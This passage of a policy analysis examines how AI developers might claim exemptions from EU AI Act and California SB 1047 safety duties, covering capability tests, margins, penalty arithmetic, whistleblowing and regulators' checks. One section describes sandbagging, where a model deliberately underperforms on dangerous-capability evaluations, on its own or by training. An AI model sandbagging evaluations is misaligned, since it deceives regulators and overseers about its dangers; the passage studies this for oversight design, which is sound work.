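Few small companies could repeat this work, which relied on OpenAI's most effective internal training methods. An outside laboratory could repeat it for them, but the computing alone might cost more than complying with the duties they hope to avoid.

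### Leaving room for later improvement

Any test shows what people could get out of a model on the day of the test. Later users may add better tools, give it more computing time for each answer, or find better ways to fine-tune it. An exemption's safety margin has to cover these improvements.

Heim and Koessler put improvements after pre-training at the equivalent of 5 to 20 times as much training compute. In the forecasting example, where a tenfold increase in compute was worth 10 points, that suggests a margin of about 7 to 13 points. If a model with a score of 70 would be dangerous, a developer should have to show a score below 63 with the smaller margin, or below 57 with the larger one. A model with a forecast of 61 would pass the first test and fail the second, even before allowing for errors in the forecast.

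A single margin will not suit every case, because some additions help much more than others. Wallace and colleagues cite earlier OpenAI work in which web browsing substantially improved results on biology tests. When they ran many copies of the model on the same question and took the most common answer, the extra computing brought no further gain. Testers should therefore include the tools that already help and reserve the margin for tools nobody has tried yet.

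The margin also has to be wider for an open model, because a stranger may improve it years later. The provider of a closed model can test it again before adding a tool and withdraw it if the result is bad. Goemans and colleagues also call for more foresight in a safety case for an open-source system.

### One model under both tests

Suppose a provider finishes training a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2026, and it scores 150 on Epoch AI's index. The leader, GPT-6 Astra, scores 167. GPT-5 reached about the new model's level in August 2025, so the new model is over a year behind the frontier.

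The finished model's results give the provider a good case under the relative test. Even if the index understates the model by 2 points and later improvements add another 5, the model would still be 10 points behind. Training compute of 12 times the EU threshold weakens the case, but the provider can use the test results to argue that the training was inefficient.

However, the Commission compares models at the time of notification. If the provider notified it in March 2026, before training, the leading model was weaker then. Assuming a straight line between the scores of GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, the best model in March would have scored about 159, only 9 points above the forecast for the new model. If the forecast could be wrong by 5 points, the gap might be as small as 4. A Commission official could reasonably find that the arguments did not "manifestly" call the presumption into question,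 even though the finished model would turn out to be well behind the leader.

The result also depends on where the Commission draws the border, since the Act refers to "the most advanced models" without specifying how many. The finished model lacks high-impact capabilities if the border is at 155 but has them if it is at 148.

The absolute test is harder to pass. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it treated the version that reasons before answering as High capability in biology and chemistry. It did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm. It had treated its earlier ChatGPT agent the same way for the same reason.

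Under California's standard, unresolved doubt would have counted against the developer, even though these ratings do not prove that a model at GPT-5's level is dangerous. To certify an equally capable model as exempt, another developer would have needed better evidence than OpenAI had. That developer probably could not have used GPT-5 as its reference model either, because OpenAI could not honestly have certified GPT-5 as exempt while it had those doubts.

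A company also can't show that a model lacks these capabilities just by offering a more capable one. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats the cheaper Terra and Luna models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, along with the flagship Sol.

The developer's best argument is that two models with the same general score can have different strengths. Its model might have reached 150 through mathematics and programming and be much weaker than GPT-5 at biology. To show this, the developer could remove the model's refusals, give it a browser, fine-tune it on biology and compare it with o3. A result well below o3's would be good evidence that the model lacks the biological weapons capabilities the law fears, but a model that is strong at programming would still have to pass the cyber tests.

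| Evidence about the new model | Relative test | Absolute test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast of 150 before training | Helpful, but the gap in March is only about 9 points | Of little use |
| Measured score of 150, against 167 for the leader | Strong support for an exemption | A reason for concern, because GPT-5 had the same score |
| Biology results well below o3's after fine-tuning | Some support | Strong support on biology, none on cyberattacks |
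| Training compute 12 times the EU threshold | Counts against an exemption | Of little use once test results exist |

The model could therefore pass the relative test but fail the absolute one. Unless the Commission designated the model separately, the EU would then lift the provider's duties even though the provider could not rule out that the model would help someone make a biological weapon.

*The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, another outside study for the Joint Research Centre, proposes a "dual-trigger" framework that combines capability triggers with safety benchmarks. An exemption process could apply this by starting with cheap general benchmarks and requiring tests for specific dangers only from providers whose models are clearly behind the leaders. The provider in this example would get through the first step and then have to decide whether the biology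 and cyber tests were worth the cost. Its duties would continue until its model passed those tests.

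## Would developers make false or strategic claims to escape the duties?

Most of the evidence for an exemption comes from the developer, which chooses and runs the tests and saves money if the regulator grants the exemption. The developer therefore has a reason to make its model look weak. Penalties can discourage false claims, but they may also lead a developer with a harmless model to decide that claiming an exemption is too risky.

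Neither California's exemption nor the EU's procedure has produced a public case, so there are no known false claims to study. Any estimate of how often developers would mislead a regulator therefore depends on what they would gain, how likely they are to get caught and the consequences if they are.

### Misleading with true statements

A developer has safer ways to mislead than inventing a test score, which carries a large risk because the employees who ran the test know the real score.

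A developer can test its model half-heartedly. A team that spends a week on prompts and tools will usually get a lower score than one that spends two months, and both can report their scores truthfully. Martino Lena points out that providers decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as decisions. She says dozens of such judgements shape a model's safety profile. If ten of them each took one point off a model's score on Epoch AI's index, the model would look nearly eight months older than it is.

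A developer can also make its model look weaker by choosing which benchmark results to submit. Suppose a new model is exactly as capable as the leading one, and both are tested on 12 benchmarks. By chance, the new model will score lower on about six of them. If its developer submits only those results, every figure is true, but the model seems to trail the leader on everything. The European Commission's (2025) guidelines don't list required benchmarks, so it could be hard to show that leaving some out broke a rule.

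Forecasts leave even more room for strategic claims. The forecast in the earlier scaling example ranged from 50 to 71 per cent. A provider that submitted 52 per cent and then trained a model that scored 68 could say that the result had surprised it. To prove otherwise, the Commission would need something like an internal email showing that the provider's researchers had expected 68.

Under California's June 2024 text, a developer could also have claimed the exemption to gain time. If it made the claim before training, the rule on good-faith errors gave it until 30 days after training to report a mistake. A developer with a 117-day training run could therefore have gone 147 days without a safety protocol or a shutdown capability. Suspending the model at that point would do the developer little harm if the release were still months away. The state could have objected only by showing bad faith.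 This would not work in the EU, where the duties continue while a claim is pending.

### Models that underperform in tests

A model can also score below its ability on a test, either because its developer trained it to or because the model itself is avoiding the consequences of a high score. Researchers call this sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) warns that bad actors could train models to defeat tests for dangerous capabilities.

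Findings on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, are mixed so far. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) summarises experiments in which researchers told models to underperform. Models with stronger reasoning and instruction-following were more prone to do so, and several closed models did it to a marked degree. These results show what models can do when asked, but are weak evidence of what they would do unprompted. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* suggests that basic monitoring would probably catch current models, but adds that researchers increasingly see such monitoring as fragile. *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem* (2025) proposes a statistical test for telling sandbagging from real weakness, but studies it in a very simple mathematical model, far from anything a regulator could use to decide a contested claim.

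A developer would gain little by making a model underperform at everything, because customers would not want it. Making it underperform only on dangerous tasks would not hurt sales. Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, is therefore a bigger threat to an absolute test like California's than to the EU's comparison with the most advanced models.

If a model sandbags without its developer's knowledge, the developer makes a false claim in good faith, and a penalty for lying has no effect. A penalty for negligence might at least encourage the developer to check for sandbagging.

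The European Commission has strong powers to check providers' claims itself. Under the implementing regulation of July 2026, it can demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's testers did, which makes it harder for the provider to prepare its next model for the same tests. But the Commission does not have to use these powers when a provider contests the presumption.

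### When does a false claim pay?

A developer that cares only about money will make a false claim if

S > q × F

where S is the amount it saves, q the chance that it is caught and penalised, and F the penalty. The penalty deters the developer only if q is greater than S / F.

The earlier, illustrative saving of €5 million was for a harmless model. The developer of a dangerous model would probably save more by escaping the full duties, because they might require it to add expensive safeguards or delay the release. It would therefore have a stronger incentive to make false claims.

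In SB 1047, the California Legislature capped the civil penalty at 10 per cent of the cost of the training compute for a first violation and 30 per cent for later ones. Given the bill's $100 million cost test, the cap for a first violation would always have exceeded $10 million. In the EU, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page, the maximum fine is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for every company with a turnover below €500 million.

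The table shows how likely a penalty must be to make a false claim unprofitable. Savings are in dollars for California and euros for the EU.

| Maximum penalty | Saving of 1 million | Saving of 5 million | Saving of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, first violation, $100 million of compute: $10 million | 10% | 50% | No chance is high enough |
| SB 1047, later violation, same compute: $30 million | 3.3% | 17% | 67% |
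| EU, turnover up to €500 million: €15 million | 6.7% | 33% | No chance is high enough |
| EU, turnover of €20 billion: €600 million | 0.2% | 0.8% | 3.3% |

If avoiding the duties saved 5 million, a large technology company in the EU would profit only if it could be almost certain that it would not be caught, while a developer in California could have profited even with a 40 per cent chance of being caught.

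These are maximum penalties, and actual ones could be much lower. The Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted. If it fined the company with €20 billion in turnover a tenth of the maximum, or €60 million, the chance of a penalty would have to exceed 8 per cent to deter it. A tenth of the small company's €15 million maximum would be €1.5 million, which is less than it saved. A start-up with €2 million in the bank might be unable to pay even a modest fine, so the threat of a larger one adds little deterrence.

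However, a developer that is caught also loses some of its saving, because it has to start meeting the duties. If it lost the whole saving, a false claim would pay only if (1 − q) × S > q × F. The chance of being caught needed to deter it would then fall to S / (S + F), which is 33 per cent for the $10 million penalty and 25 per cent for the €15 million one. The true figures lie between these and the ones for a developer that keeps its whole saving, because a developer caught after a year must protect its model from then on but keeps what it saved during that year.

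California's courts could also have awarded damages or ordered the deletion of the model. If a developer risked losing a $100 million model as well as paying the $10 million penalty, a 5 per cent chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. However, a court could have ordered deletion only after harm to people or property, after a theft, or when there was an imminent threat to public safety. A false claim about a model that had not yet hurt anyone would therefore normally have risked only the $10 million penalty. The bill also barred civil penalties for violations before 2026.

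The California text anticipated one way of avoiding the penalty, which was to put the model in a subsidiary with no assets. If a developer had purposely and unreasonably set up its companies to avoid liability, and this would have frustrated the recovery of penalties, a court would have had to hold the affiliated companies liable too.

### Can the Commission fine a provider for misleading arguments?

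The EU figures in the table are based on the assumption that the Commission can fine a provider for misleading arguments against systemic-risk status, but the Act is unclear on this point.

Article 101(1)(b) lets the European Commission fine a provider that intentionally or negligently "failed to comply with a request" under Article 91, "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The second part could be read broadly to cover anything a provider tells the Commission, including the arguments it files under Article 52(2), or narrowly to cover only replies to formal requests under Article 91.

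There is some support for the narrow reading, that the fines for misleading information cover only information the Commission has requested. According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, every request for information must mention the fines for misleading answers. A provider that volunteers arguments under Article 52 gets no such warning. The Commission's summary of Article 101, which is not legally binding, also refers to requested information. The implementing regulation requires a provider's submissions to be "correct, complete and not misleading" only when the provider is replying to preliminary findings in proceedings for a fine.

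The best argument for the broad reading is that, under the narrow one, a provider could be fined for a misleading answer about its copyright policy but not for a misleading claim that released it from all its systemic-risk duties. Still, courts are usually reluctant to interpret an unclear penalty broadly, so the Commission could not count on winning.

The European Commission might instead rely on Article 101(1)(a), which covers infringements of the Act's "relevant provisions". But the text of Article 52 that the Commission published contains no express ban on misleading arguments. In this part of its guidelines, the Commission mentions a fine only for a provider that fails to notify it of a model.

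If neither route works, the Commission's main sanction is to withdraw its acceptance. Under the guidelines, the model then "becomes" one with systemic risk, which suggests that the duties begin at that point rather than at the original filing. The provider would keep everything it had saved until then. F in the formula would therefore be zero, and a false claim would benefit the provider however likely the Commission was to discover it.

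The Commission can largely solve this problem without changing the law by sending the provider a formal request under Article 91 after receiving its arguments. Mondaq describes these requests as a way to check compliance with Articles 53 and 55. The provider must still evaluate the model under Article 55 while it contests the classification, so the Commission could ask for all its test results. A misleading answer would then clearly expose the provider to a fine.

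The Commission can also impose a fine only within five years of the conduct, or of its end if the conduct continues. Each step in an investigation restarts the five-year period, normally up to a maximum of ten years in total. If a provider files misleading arguments on 25 January 2027 and the filing counts as a single act, the Commission must take its first investigative step by January 2032.

### Who would find out?

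Some false claims are easier to detect than others. Anyone can run general benchmarks on a model once it is on sale, so if a provider told the Commission that its model would be far behind the leaders and it matches them, the Commission can find out within weeks. It is harder to prove that the provider knew this in advance, but the Commission can reconsider the exemption without that proof. A false claim that a model cannot help to make a biological weapon could go unnoticed for years, because few outsiders have the skill, permission and secure facilities to test it.

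False claims are harder for outsiders to detect when the claims are confidential. Customers and researchers may see that a model is strong without knowing that its provider described it as weak. A complete public list of systemic-risk models would help, because people would ask why a leading model was missing from it.

Employees know more than outsiders about whether a developer's claims are true. California's bill would have barred developers from preventing employees from reporting violations to the Attorney General, or retaliating against those who did. The same protection would have covered contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities. Developers would also have needed an anonymous internal channel for complaints, which they would have had to share at least quarterly with officers and directors who had no conflict of interest.

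The EU has added similar channels. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the Commission has launched a confidential whistleblower tool and can interview companies' staff during investigations. According to The Brussels Times, companies that build on a general-purpose model can report its provider through a separate channel. These companies may be the first outsiders to notice that a model can do more than its provider admits.

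A false claim is much more likely to be reported if more employees know about it. Suppose each employee who knows has a 3 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others. If 20 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.97²⁰, or about 46 per cent. If only five know, it is 14 per cent. With the maximum EU fine for a small company, the risk of being reported would deter a false claim that saved €5 million if 20 people knew, but not if only five did. A rule that requires several people to run and sign the tests therefore makes lying riskier for the company.

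Under the California bill, the person who signed a certificate would have risked a perjury charge, while the company would have received most of the saving. An employee asked to sign a doubtful certificate would therefore have had a good reason to refuse. Article 52 creates no equivalent risk for individuals.

The Commission could also check a sample of the claims it accepts. The earlier forecast suggested that 17 models released in 2026 would have a plausible case for an exemption. If all 17 claimed one and a thorough check had a 70 per cent chance of exposing a false claim, the Commission would have to check nine of them to keep the chance of catching any given false claim above 33 per cent. KIRO 7 reports that the AI Office is adding 38 staff, but they have much else to monitor.

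A provider also has to believe that the Commission will impose a fine after discovering a false claim. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports on an open letter in which researchers and civil-society groups argued that the regime's credibility depends on using penalties where appropriate. They wrote it amid American criticism of EU digital rules. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under the Digital Markets Act, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

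If political pressure led the Commission to fine only half the providers it catches, the chance of detection needed to deter a small company would double from 33 to 67 per cent. For the company with €20 billion in turnover, it would rise only from 0.8 to 1.7 per cent, so a large maximum fine can still deter companies when enforcement is unreliable.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. That makes sense for preventing disasters, but regulators would then be less likely to catch false claims by mid-ranking providers, which are the most likely to seek an exemption.

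### Weak for the regulator, leading for the customers

A provider that tells the Commission its model is mediocre may find it awkward to advertise the same model as the best in the world. Commission officials read the advertisements too. Commissioner Virkkunen has said AI companies' warnings about catastrophe could be partly marketing, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. She added that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

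Advertising already affects a product's legal status elsewhere in the AI Act. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes draft guidance from May 2026 on high-risk AI systems, which are applications in sensitive fields such as recruitment. A system's status depends on its intended purpose, which the Commission looks for in sales material as well as technical documents. If the provider presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not exclude high-risk uses, the system counts as high-risk.

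The rules for systemic-risk models do not mention sales material, but the Commission can still compare it with a provider's arguments. This would restrain a provider that claimed overall leadership. It would do less to restrain one that advertised the best value for money or the best model for Polish legal documents, since either claim can be true of a model well behind the frontier.

### Staying below the threshold instead

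A developer may be able to avoid the duties without making any claim, by reducing its training compute to stay below the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) estimates that, among the techniques mentioned earlier, reusing an existing model can reduce training compute by a factor of up to about ten, and expanding a smaller model can cut it by between 20 and 76 per cent.

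Suppose a company plans a model that would take 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train from scratch. With the largest saving from expansion, training would take 0.24 × 4 × 10²⁵, or 9.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just below the EU threshold. The company would not have to notify the Commission under the compute presumption or argue that the model was weak, and it could advertise the model however it liked. If the Commission noticed the model, it could still designate it.

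A company with the skill to build a frontier model below the threshold can legally avoid the presumption and has little reason to lie, which limits how much harm false claims can add. A company that is already above the threshold, or cannot train efficiently enough to stay below it, has more reason to lie. Stricter checks on exemptions could also push some developers to design models that use less compute, and the regulator would then know less about those models than it would have learned from a weak application.

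### Self-certification in other fields

American food law has long allowed an even looser form of self-certification than California's SB 1047 would have. A company can decide for itself that an ingredient is "generally recognized as safe" and start using it without telling the Food and Drug Administration, so the regulator cannot count these decisions or check a sample of them. SB 1047 would have avoided that problem by making developers send the state a certificate with their reasons.

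Article 6(3) of the AI Act is a closer comparison. It exempts some AI systems in high-risk fields if they do only minor work, such as preparing information for a person who makes the decision. Providers assess their own systems but must register exempt ones in an EU database. The database gives authorities a list of claims to check, but not the evidence behind them.

Mayer Brown's examples from the draft guidance show how narrow the exemption is. A tool that points a recruiter to relevant data may qualify, but one that recommends a particular candidate does not. A tool that writes a job description could be exempt if a person chose the qualifications, but would be high-risk if it chose them itself.

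A provider could exploit these distinctions by describing a recommendation as "relevant data". An honest provider whose tool occasionally suggests a missing qualification might give up the exemption to be safe. It is too early to know which response will be more common, because the EU has postponed the duties for these systems until 2 December 2027.

### Honest developers who never claim an exemption

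Under California's bill, an honest developer's main worry would have been discovering a mistake too late. Suppose a developer could lose a $100 million model and pay a $10 million penalty if it was mistaken, and the exemption would save it $5 million. Claiming the exemption is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is below 5 / 110, or about 4.5 per cent. A developer that was 95 per cent sure its claim was correct would therefore not have made it, even though its assurance might have been legally reasonable.

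A careful developer faced less risk than that calculation suggests, because the bill removed the developer's protection only if the exemption was "unreasonable". But a company's lawyers might not have relied on a test that no court had interpreted.

In the EU, an honest provider faces less legal risk because the Commission can fine it only for intentional or negligent conduct. The larger obstacles to contesting the status are the cost of gathering evidence and uncertainty about what evidence is enough, since there are no published decisions to learn from. Some providers may also prefer to keep the details of their training private. In the earlier example, contesting the status was worthwhile only if the chance of success was above 10 per cent, and a cautious provider may estimate its chance as lower than that.

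Uncertainty does not deter every company, as the challenges under the Digital Markets Act show, but those came from large companies that could withstand losing.

When honest developers don't claim exemptions, a larger share of the remaining claims are false. Suppose 20 developers have harmless models and five have dangerous ones they are willing to misrepresent. If all 25 claim an exemption, one claim in five is false. If uncertainty deters 15 of the honest developers but none of the dishonest ones, half of the remaining ten claims are false. A regulator that notices this will demand stronger evidence, and more honest developers may then give up. Clear pass marks and affordable independent tests would persuade some of them to apply and make it harder for the five dishonest developers to succeed.
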